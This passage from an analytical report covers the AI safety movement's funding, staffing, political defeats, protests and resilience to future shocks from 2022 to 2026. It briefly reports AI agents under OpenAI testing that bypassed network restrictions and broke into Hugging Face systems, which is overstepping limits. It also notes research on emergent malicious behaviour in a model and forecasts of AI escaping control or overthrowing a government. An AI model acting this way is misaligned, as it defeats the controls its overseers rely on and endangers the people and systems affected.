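A forecast made in 2022 gives a rough idea of the trend. It extrapolated the growth of technical research up to that year and predicted 484 FTEs for 2025. The later count was 620, 28% more, which suggests that the field grew beyond its earlier trend. Employment could have dipped in 2023, since the two counts are three years apart, but the dip would have to have been short. By February 2024, senior people in the field were describing a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety.

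### Why the two fared differently

Open Philanthropy's funding helps to explain why AI safety did not shrink. Open Philanthropy survived, and it had been more than twice as large a funder of the field as the Future Fund. Tallinn's fund also gave AI safety about $13 million in its first round of 2023, nearly twice what it had given in all of 2022, and the US National Science Foundation started a $20 million research programme on safe AI, a quarter of it funded by Open Philanthropy. But Open Philanthropy supported effective altruism as well, and its offer to the Future Fund's stranded grantees covered people who were building the movement, so its funding can't alone explain why AI safety grew while effective altruism declined. Open Philanthropy couldn't replace pledges, small donations and newsletter readers, which AI safety had never needed much.

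The release of ChatGPT is a better candidate for the main cause of the field's growth. It acted as a trigger event, although there was no accident, and the field already had organisations, training programmes and a set of arguments. If it was the main cause, policy work should have grown faster than technical work, because ministers and journalists suddenly wanted advice, and growth in policy work should have picked up in 2023. Both happened. The field also attracted newcomers faster than it could train them. By early 2024, experienced people thought it was short of mentors and managers rather than juniors.

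Effective altruism's numbers fell even though ChatGPT might have been expected to help it as well, since the movement had been warning about AI for years and could have welcomed the newcomers to AI safety. One possible reason is that newcomers no longer had to enter the field through effective altruism. In 2015, someone worried about advanced AI would have met few people outside the movement who shared the worry, but in 2023 they could apply to a government institute or a start-up. Some recruiters had also found that talking about AI safety brought in more people than talking about effective altruism.

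It is hard to judge how much AI safety gained from distancing itself from the name "effective altruism". The survey shows that many people dropped the name, as neural-network researchers had once dropped theirs. A fair test would compare organisations with close ties to effective altruism with similar ones that had none, but the staff lists don't record such ties. The polls suggest that the name mattered less than insiders feared, since few outsiders connected it with FTX. It may still have mattered to the few people who were deciding whether to hire someone or answer a call. Opponents of regulation quickly described AI safety as a cult, and its connection to a convicted fraudster made that easier.

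New employers account for less of the growth than one might expect. In the 2025 lists, 135 people worked at the British AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American centre for AI standards, all of which began in 2023 or 2024. They make up just under a fifth of the increase, and without them the field would still have had well over twice its 2022 staff. New companies added more, among them Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks and had 29 people. These jobs mattered more than their number suggests, because governments and investors paid for them and the collapse of a donor couldn't end them. They were partly a result of ChatGPT, so they aren't a separate explanation for the growth.

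### Recovery or redirection

The AI safety field changed direction after FTX collapsed, but "recovery" hardly describes what happened, as there is no sign that its staff ever fell much below the 2022 level. In 2022 the field had three technical researchers for every person in policy or advocacy, and in 2025 it had six for every five. More of its people worked for governments and companies, and fewer described themselves as effective altruists. Most of this would probably have happened without the bankruptcy, since ChatGPT gave governments their own reasons to hire. FTX's collapse more clearly caused the field's heavier dependence on one foundation and its members' reluctance to use the name "effective altruism".

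The collapse of FTX and the release of ChatGPT were too close together for these figures to separate their effects on the size of the AI safety field. Biosecurity offers a possible comparison. By June 2022 the Future Fund had given about $30 million to work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes, about 50% more than it had given to AI, and that work got no similar boost from ChatGPT. Counting biosecurity staff from 2022 to 2025 in the same way would give some idea of the effect of losing FTX alone, though the count would have to allow for the public's fading interest in pandemics after Covid-19.

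The contrast between AI safety's growth and effective altruism's decline is weaker than it looks, because people moved from one to the other. Rethink Priorities, for example, started a think tank on AI policy. A student who stopped running an effective altruism group in 2023 and joined an AI safety institute counts as a loss for one and a gain for the other, even if they kept working on the same problem. If many people made this move, AI safety's growth caused part of effective altruism's decline, and FTX caused less of it than the timing suggests.

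## AI risk advocates after political defeats, lost positions and violence

FTX's collapse cost AI risk work money, and over the next three years the people doing that work lost influence. They lost two seats on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, then an institute at Oxford and a large research team. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that many of them had worked for. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, and campaigners who had never called for violence had to answer questions about the attack.

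### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. Many people in AI safety saw this as a safeguard. Two of the six directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. On 17 November they and two other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

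More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, its largest investor. Many also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at an $86 billion company valuation. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. The following March, a law firm working for the new board concluded that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety.

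Even if the law firm was right, AI safety lost something, because staff and investors had reversed a decision that the directors had the legal right to make. OpenAI replaced some of the lost expertise nine months later, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who studies the safety of AI models, joined the board and its safety committee. But any director who considers dismissing Altman now knows that the last attempt ended with his return.

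Toner kept her job at a Georgetown University think tank on technology and security and later ran it. In May 2024 she and McCauley wrote in The Economist that AI companies couldn't reliably govern themselves and that governments had to regulate them.

### Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival, which few universities took seriously at the time. Several people who later led work on AI governance started there. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

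By the institute's own account, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The freeze came two years before FTX failed and more than two years before Bostrom apologised for an offensive email from the 1990s, so neither scandal can have started the decline. Both would have made it harder to argue for saving the institute.

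The slow closure also gave people time to leave. The institute's AI governance group became a separate organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021. Anders Sandberg went to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, Toby Ord moved to an AI governance programme elsewhere in Oxford, and Bostrom continued his work at a small non-profit. Owain Evans now runs Truthful AI in Berkeley. Its researchers reported in 2025 that training a language model to write insecure code could also make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

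The institute's best-known researchers therefore kept working in the field. Nobody has rebuilt the institute, where philosophers could spend years on an unfashionable question without a company or government minister expecting an answer. Oxford's closest equivalent, the Global Priorities Institute, closed in 2025.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI split the remaining staff among its other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Former staff told Fortune that the team never received the promised computing power.

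The people who left OpenAI found new positions quickly. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving to lead similar work, and several colleagues followed. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June, and it had raised $1 billion by September. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team that spring, started the AI Futures Project and published *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might escape control. In October OpenAI also closed the team that advised it on readiness for human-level AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, later founded an institute to promote outside audits of AI companies.

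Researchers can't take their employer's computers with them when they leave, so the loss could have been much worse if no other company with large computing resources had wanted the work. Anthropic wanted it, and the moves made AI safety more dependent on Anthropic.

The departures also led campaigners to demand that AI companies give staff the right to warn the public about dangers. Kokotajlo had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on such agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for the right to warn the public in an open letter.

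### What California and New York gave up

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its backers included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and Encode, a youth group, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress opposed it. That August, Wiener removed a proposed regulator from the bill and limited the state's power to sue over careless practices that had not yet caused harm. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

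The concessions had won over some critics, and the legislature passed the bill easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, so it could miss small but dangerous ones and give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more openness from companies and protection for employees who report dangers. Wiener built a second bill, SB 53, around these ideas. Encode and another backer of SB 1047 supported the new bill, and so did Anthropic. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

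New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments of early 2026 removed the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

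| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Guard against catastrophic harm and hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
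| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Advocates mainly gave up the power to stop a release. Under SB 53, a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it obeys the law. In return, advocates got public plans, incident reports to the state, and the legal protection for employees that the 2024 letter had sought from companies. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours counts the California law among the movement's "real wins" in *It's still up to us in 2027*. Whether it was a good trade depends on whether anyone uses the plans to catch companies violating them, and on whether later laws add penalties large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

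Federal politicians could still undo both laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### A campaign against the campaigners

The industry organised against AI safety groups while SB 53 was still before the legislature. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), to discourage politicians from regulating AI. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the PAC started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

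That autumn, several non-profits that had criticised OpenAI revealed that it had subpoenaed them as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. The founder of The Midas Project, a tiny watchdog among them, said insurers had then refused to cover the group. Answering a subpoena is a small expense for a large company, but it may force a group with a handful of staff to stop other work.

The election campaign went less well for the industry than its early funding had suggested. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September 2026, though this is weak evidence that the campaign had failed, because a committee can still have plenty left to spend. Hashim and Irwin describe committees that favour AI safety as a major source of campaign money. The safety side also relied partly on industry money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports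 candidates who favour AI safeguards. If voters see the contest as one between rival AI companies, that money could make the safety groups somewhat less credible.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the man had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a network of groups campaigning to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

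It was the second such alarm in five months. In November 2025 OpenAI had told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place because of a possible threat from a co-founder of Stop AI, a smaller and more confrontational group. Stop AI said it had warned the police and the companies about him.

In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the movement's apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, replies in the same article that people too easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force.

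Weiss-Blatt's argument is hard to dismiss, since someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may think almost anything is justified. But it also applies to the companies, whose own executives have said that AI could end humanity. Transformer offers a different explanation, that AI safety advocates raised the alarm before building a broad movement in which frightened people could do something useful. We can't tell from a single attack which explanation is right.

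The effect on public opinion is also unclear. Transformer found many Reddit and Instagram users cheering the attack while people in AI safety condemned it, but comments from people who choose to post are weak evidence of what most people thought. The article also cites an NBC News poll in which voters felt worse about AI than about the US immigration enforcement agency, but people who dislike AI may also distrust its opponents. To measure the attack's effect, pollsters would have had to ask about the campaign groups before and after it, and nobody appears to have done so.

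PauseAI continued its work after the attack. PauseAI US's *PauseCon US* had invited volunteers to Washington from 11 to 14 April, starting the day after the attack, to learn lobbying and meet their representatives. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, one participant describes useful training, meetings and a protest, and came away more favourable to PauseAI. People put off by the attack would have been less likely to attend, so this account can't rule out that PauseAI lost supporters elsewhere.

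### What funders did

The Survival and Flourishing Fund now says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. It also won't recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

The ban on advocating violence doesn't restrict peaceful groups. The other part is much vaguer and might cover a blockade or a poster calling executives murderers. The history of American gun research suggests that people who are unsure what a rule forbids will also avoid things it allows. Some campaigners may therefore soften their language more than the fund wants.

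In September, the fund's chief executive admitted that its 2026 grant round had already caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications they had recommended went no further. The fund had also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, though it says they had no veto. On 3 October it withdrew a grant recommendation for one researcher over public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It didn't publicly link the decision to the policy on violence, so the two may be unrelated.

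The fund's donors stayed after the attack. The fund recommended about $63 million in its main round, compared with $34 million in 2025, and the round gained a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who supplied almost half. But little of the field's money seems to reach protest groups. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots organisations "very underfunded" compared with other AI safety work, though Gates founded one such group and is obviously sympathetic to them.

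### From 50 volunteers a week to 681

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing bypassed network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Both events worked as triggers, though nobody had died.

PauseAI had been getting about 50 volunteer sign-ups a week. That doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The figures come from PauseAI, which has an interest in looking popular. The Guardian reported them in an early October article, which the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva republished. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian summary on Srednja.hr, also credits them to the Guardian.

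PauseAI doesn't appear to have published how many of the newcomers stayed. In the earlier example of an accident that sends people to a campaign's website, 4% of those who signed up were still active a year later. At that rate, about 27 of the newcomers from PauseAI's record week would still be active after a year. The rate could be several times higher because these people had offered to volunteer, but even 20% would mean only about 136.

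Turnout at protests grew much less than sign-ups.

| Protest | Before the Hugging Face incident | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| London | A few dozen in summer 2025; about 300 in February 2026 | Hundreds |
| San Francisco | Nearly 200 in March 2026 | About 150 |

The February figure for London comes from Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* and the November one from Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* and Enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race* give the figures for San Francisco, where the same group organised both protests. The group had announced rallies in about 20 cities for the November weekend, so some supporters may have gone to one closer to home. The counts are rough, but they show no rise like the jump in sign-ups.

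Opposition to data centres may be growing faster. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old conservation charity, told the Guardian that its list of supporters had grown from 400 to 4,000. People who oppose data centres may care about power lines and green fields rather than human extinction. They could give AI risk groups the broad support that climate campaigners lacked in 2010, but they would also expect a say in the movement's aims.

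Coxon's warning is tied to 2030, so the movement could lose credibility if that year arrives without a disaster. The more immediate problem is that most people who share the worry don't rank it highly. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* reports that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't yet consider the issue extremely important.

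### The dispute over civil disobedience

PauseAI doesn't allow civil disobedience. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) recounts that Guido Reichstadter met a fellow activist through PauseAI and that both wanted more confrontational tactics. Reichstadter helped found Stop AI. In September 2025 he went on a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. The strike got press coverage and inspired a similar protest in London, but Anthropic did not respond.

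Direct action became more common in 2026. Pull The Plug, a British group of about 300 members that began in January, interrupted industry events. In August a court jailed Wynd Kaufmyn for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. Formosa Deportiva describes her as probably the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action. Protesters also demonstrated at Anthropic, where safety researchers leaving OpenAI had gone two years earlier. Police arrested demonstrators at its headquarters on 19 November, the day the company first sold shares to the public (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

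Four days after the arrests, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike there. He wanted the company to give up recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He also asked it to stop developing AI altogether and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). No company is likely to agree to that, so the strike makes more sense as an attempt to get attention.

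By the tenth day of one man's hunger strike, on 2 December, the AI safety movement was arguing about how far it should go. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates consider the risk and how willing they are to take drastic measures. This gap makes them look insincere to some outsiders, who doubt that someone who only writes to a senator really expects everyone to die within a few years.

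*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* describes a familiar escalation in which campaigners warn of a danger, are ignored, hold protests, and turn to direct action when the protests also fail. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, told the Guardian that direct action was "extremely counterproductive" because companies could call the protesters criminals and turn the public against the whole movement.

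A blockade that loses more support than it wins is a worse idea in an emergency than at any other time, so the case for one depends on how the public reacts. The evidence on that is mixed. When Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in 2022, Markus Ostarek and colleagues found that people who had become more aware of the group grew slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity. This may not carry over to AI risk groups, because Friends of the Earth was already well known and none of them is. At Seabrook, mass arrests helped the anti-nuclear movement grow in 1977, but more militant tactics two years later did not.

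Groups on opposite sides of the dispute still work together. PauseAI UK organised the London march of February 2026 with Pull The Plug and called it a great success of coalition building. The joint march gave both groups a bigger crowd, but PauseAI may also be held responsible for whatever Pull The Plug does next. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* describes the group as non-violent, and the group planned its own march for 5 December to call for regulation.

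Few people in this argument defend violence, but Lubrano told the Guardian that more people could be drawn to it if governments ignore demands for accountability. If he is right, a movement that forbids even peaceful disobedience might lose some frustrated members to people who accept violence. Encouraging peaceful disobedience, though, might get more members used to breaking the law. Nobody has tested either possibility among AI campaigners.

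### Which losses lasted

| Loss | First replacement | Still missing | Change in aims or tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats on OpenAI's board, November 2023 | One safety researcher after nine months | A board that can overrule the chief executive in practice | Less trust in companies to govern themselves |
| Future of Humanity Institute, April 2024 | New posts for its best-known staff, some before it closed | A university home for open-ended work | Little |
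| Superalignment team, May 2024 | Two weeks for Leike, about a month for Sutskever | The computing OpenAI had promised | Demand for protection of employees who speak out |
| SB 1047, September 2024 | A narrower law after one year | Audits and the power to stop a release | From safety duties to disclosure |
| Reputation after the attack, April 2026 | No measured fall to recover from | Unknown | Stricter conditions from one funder |

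People recovered fastest from losing their positions, because companies and donors wanted to hire or fund them. They took longer to regain formal power, and what they regained was weaker. This is partly because a researcher needs only one willing employer, while a law needs a majority of legislators and a governor's signature.

The veto of SB 1047 changed the movement's aims most clearly. Wiener and his allies stopped asking the state to prevent the release of dangerous models and instead asked it to make companies disclose how they manage risks. New York eventually adopted nearly the same approach. The defeat in OpenAI's boardroom probably mattered too, but SB 1047 was under way before Toner and McCauley publicly called for regulation, so many advocates had evidently come to support regulation without their influence.

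The turn to protest owed less to any of these losses. Stop AI was already active before the attack, and the largest rise in volunteers followed news about the AI companies. The movement had settled for less in state legislatures, but by autumn 2026 many campaigners were asking for much more than SB 1047 had offered. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that activists rallied outside OpenAI in October for a freeze on rapid AI development, and Rodriguez notes that Congress had several proposals to slow the most advanced AI or ban the automation of AI research.

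## What another shock would do to AI risk work

The people who lost their positions at OpenAI and Oxford found new ones quickly because other companies and donors were ready to pay them. Recovery from another shock would depend heavily on whether that money was still available. In 2026, a large part of it came from a few technology fortunes.

### How much depends on one donor

Manifund, a platform for small grants, publishes a bulletin on the main donors to AI safety. Its November 2026 figures include roughly $566 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $409 million, or 72%. The total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, of which Coefficient is expected to give $1 billion, or 54%.

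Both shares are rough. The list counts some money twice, such as grants from Coefficient that the training organisation BlueDot Impact passes on. Coefficient's $1 billion also covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. The bulletin identifies about $530 million in 2026 grants, so the AI part might end up near $600 million, which would lower the share to 41%. But the list also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI that had not published these grants by November. Excluding that money would raise the 54% to 62%.

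Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplied almost half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and was expected to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new body that pools donors in a similar way. If a researcher has grants from all three organizations, a decision by Moskovitz could cut every one of those grants, even though she might think she had three separate funders.

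The couple's share of the field's funding may be slightly lower than Coefficient's. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that other donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025 across all causes. If other donors also provide a fifth of its AI money, the couple supply about 45% of the funding on the 2026 list.

Supporters of a second large funder argue that one programme officer's mistake can close a good organisation if nobody else can cover its budget. They add that a single funder has blind spots, and that the same team can't easily judge both a $100,000 grant and a $100 million one. The main worry about adding a funder is that harmful projects would have more chances to get money. If each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly backing such a project, the chance that at least one of two independent funders backs it is 19%. A new funder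 would also hire from the same small pool of experienced grantmakers.

The case for a second funder still seems stronger, because two funders who compare notes can catch many of each other's mistakes.

### The largest donor stops

There is no sign that Moskovitz and Tuna want to stop funding AI risk work. Coefficient Giving wrote in March 2026 that their foundation, Good Ventures, was eager to give faster. But even long-term funders can leave a field. The MacArthur Foundation had funded nuclear security for 36 years when it decided to stop.

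If Coefficient made no new AI grants from the start of 2027, and $600 million of its 2026 money had gone to AI, the listed funders' combined giving would fall by 41%, from about $1.45 billion to $850 million. If the other funders then gave 25% more each year, they would make up the loss in 2.4 years. It would take 5.6 years at 10% a year, and about nine months if they doubled their giving every year. Doubling is conceivable, because these funders gave about $157 million in 2025 and expect to give more than five times as much in 2026, although some of these expectations are only targets.

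If Coefficient kept paying existing grants for a year and its grantees had six months of reserves, a group that got 41% of its income from Coefficient could avoid cuts for about 27 months. That is nearly long enough for other funders to replace the lost income if their giving grew 25% a year. A group that got all its income from Coefficient would run out of money after 18 months, almost a year too soon. If a third of Coefficient's AI money goes to groups like the second, work worth about 14% of the listed spending would stop for most of a year.

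New donors would also need people to choose the grants. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has about 75 of the 140 full-time grantmaking staff at the listed funders. Other donors could hire some of them, which would probably shorten the recovery more than spending the same amount on advertising for applications.

A smaller loss of funding in 2026 gives some idea of how a funder might be replaced. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid many individual researchers, gave away $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. By then BlueDot had begun making small grants on a large scale, so individual researchers had somewhere else to apply almost at once. By November it had made 1,276 of these grants, worth $9.15 million. But Coefficient is one of BlueDot's main funders, so the replacement made the field more dependent on Coefficient.

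Much of the work would change as well as shrink. Coefficient gave $157 million to technical safety research in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The other large funders have different priorities, such as restrictions on AI, governance in Asia and Europe, or protection against biological and cyber attacks. Technical researchers who lost their grants would probably look for jobs at AI companies, which pay more than charities and already want their skills.

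### AI shares fall

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and closed its first day of trading valued at about $1.75 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the stakes of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six co-founders at nearly $150 billion. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* reports that thousands of employees became millionaires.

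Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). This projection assumes that OpenAI also lists its shares, which it has put off until 2027 (Business Standard, *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*). Stan points out that independent checks on AI companies increasingly depend on what investors think those companies are worth.

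Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter shared an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's chatbot Claude and would have guessed higher. These are rough guesses, but they are high enough to make the case worth working through. The next table assumes that gifts fall in proportion to the donors' wealth.

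| Funder | Expected for AI in 2026 | Assumed fall in giving | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $600 million | 32% | $408 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 80% | $50 million |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | None | $100 million |
| All others listed | $502 million | 40% | $301 million |
| Total | $1,452 million | 41% | $859 million |

Coefficient's 32% assumes that two-fifths of the wealth behind it would fall with AI shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* says that Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets, and that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a stake of at most 0.8% of Anthropic into another non-profit. A 0.8% stake would have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Two-fifths is therefore near the top of the plausible range for Anthropic alone, although Moskovitz and Tuna's other technology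 shares might fall too. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, but its donors could still lose money in a wider crash. The 40% for the other funders is a guess.

On these assumptions, a crash would remove about as much funding as losing Coefficient, and the money would be harder to replace because the remaining funders would be poorer too. If giving then grew by 10% a year, it would take 5.5 years to return to its old level. Foundations could shorten the recovery by spending more of their savings while share prices were low. Their shares might take a long time to regain their value, however. The Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters after March 2000 and took 15 years to return to its peak.

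Losing gifts that donors are expected to make could do more damage. If 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than the whole 2026 list. An 80% fall would leave $400 million. Organisations that had hired expecting the full amount would be in the same position as people who planned around the FTX Future Fund's promises. They may learn soon whether the money will arrive, because PitchBook, a financial data firm, expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for Anthropic's shares, as early investors become free to sell.

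One of Chen's commenters suggests that funding would be worth much less after a crash. If the shares fell because AI had stopped improving, AI risk work would have more time. But if they fell because a cheaper rival took the customers or a government took over a company, AI would keep improving while the safety money disappeared. Companies would then probably keep the safety work that customers pay for, such as security and reliability, and cut research on dangers that are still some years away. Governments could take on some of that research, but their existing grants are small. A joint American defence and science programme, for example, offers universities about $1.5 million per project for a year.

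### A central figure leaves

Some people in AI safety hold several important positions at once. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, leads the Alignment Research Center, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's main AI agency. If he retired, three institutions would have to replace him at the same time.

The loss to the whole field would still be small by the measures economists used in medicine. Suppose a leading researcher's subfield has 60 people, a tenth of the technical researchers counted in 2025. If half of them have worked with the leader and newcomers arrive at half the medical rate, the subfield's output would fall by about 8%. That is the work of about five people, less than 1% of technical research. The medical studies suggest that the output of the leader's coauthors would not fully recover, so newcomers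 would have to make up the difference, and they would work on their own topics.

Coefficient Giving has already had a loss of this kind. Three of its longest-serving AI strategists, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, left during 2025. Its giving kept growing, and Coefficient took it as a good sign that groups such as METR, which assesses the dangers of AI systems, could now employ people like them. But it also said it needed researchers who could turn big ideas into funding plans, and rebuilding that team was still only a possible priority in March 2026.

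Smaller funders are more exposed. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give away $40 million in 2026 with about one full-time employee. At Schmidt Sciences, a foundation for scientific research, the head of the AI safety programme left in July 2026. By November it had not named a successor or published the results, due that summer, of two calls for proposals. The delay may have had other causes, but it suggests that relying on a few people can delay grants even after a donor has decided to spend the money.

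Most posts like these could probably be filled in six to twelve months. Advocacy groups may take longer if members disagree about who should lead. After PauseAI's international and American organisations split acrimoniously in 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, which sides with the international one, explained to Americans which of three groups they might join. Having to choose among them may deter newcomers who only want to help.

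### A forecast of danger fails

In late 2026 several well-known people warned of danger within about a year. Christiano said that a swarm of AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #194* that Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has AI rapidly improving itself in 2027.

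The same post warns that critics will call these people discredited if 2027 passes quietly. It says they should lose some credibility, about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. His final forecast gave her a 71% chance, while some rivals gave her 99%. Someone who split their trust equally between Silver and such a rival before the vote should have given Silver 42% of it after a Clinton victory, since 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.99) = 0.42. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance of disaster in 2027, compared with a rival who gave 1%, would fall further after a quiet year, to 17%.

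The worst damage would probably be political. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 250 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so advocates of a strong law need many Republicans too. If 2027 passes quietly, they will have to win those votes in 2028, when opponents can point to the failed forecast.

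Donations should hold up better than volunteer recruitment, because donors who follow the subject closely know that a forecast is a range, and Coefficient spreads its grants across fast and slow scenarios. A reasonable guess is that a quiet 2027 would halve the number of new volunteers and reduce donations by 5%. Effective altruism took about three years to return to its previous size after FTX collapsed, but AI risk work might need only one or two, because a new accident or a much more capable model could revive concern at any time. Campaigners would do better with proposals that don't depend on a date, such as stricter controls on chip exports and measures to stop the theft of AI models, which Wiblin thinks both parties might support.

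| Shock | Loss in the first two years | Likely replacement | Time to recover to level | Where the work goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest donor stops | 41% of listed giving; about 14% of the work stops for a time | Other large donors | 2–3 years, or under one if AI wealth arrives | Companies, and other donors' priorities |
| AI shares fall by 80% | 41% of listed giving, and most of the expected new money | Governments and donors outside technology | 3–6 years | Security and reliability work; universities |
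| A central figure leaves | Under 1% of technical work; more in one subfield or fund | Deputies and newcomers | 6–12 months for the post, years for close colleagues | Newcomers' topics |
| A forecast fails | About 5% of donations, half of new volunteers and some political access | New evidence or another trigger event | 1–3 years | Measures that don't depend on a date |

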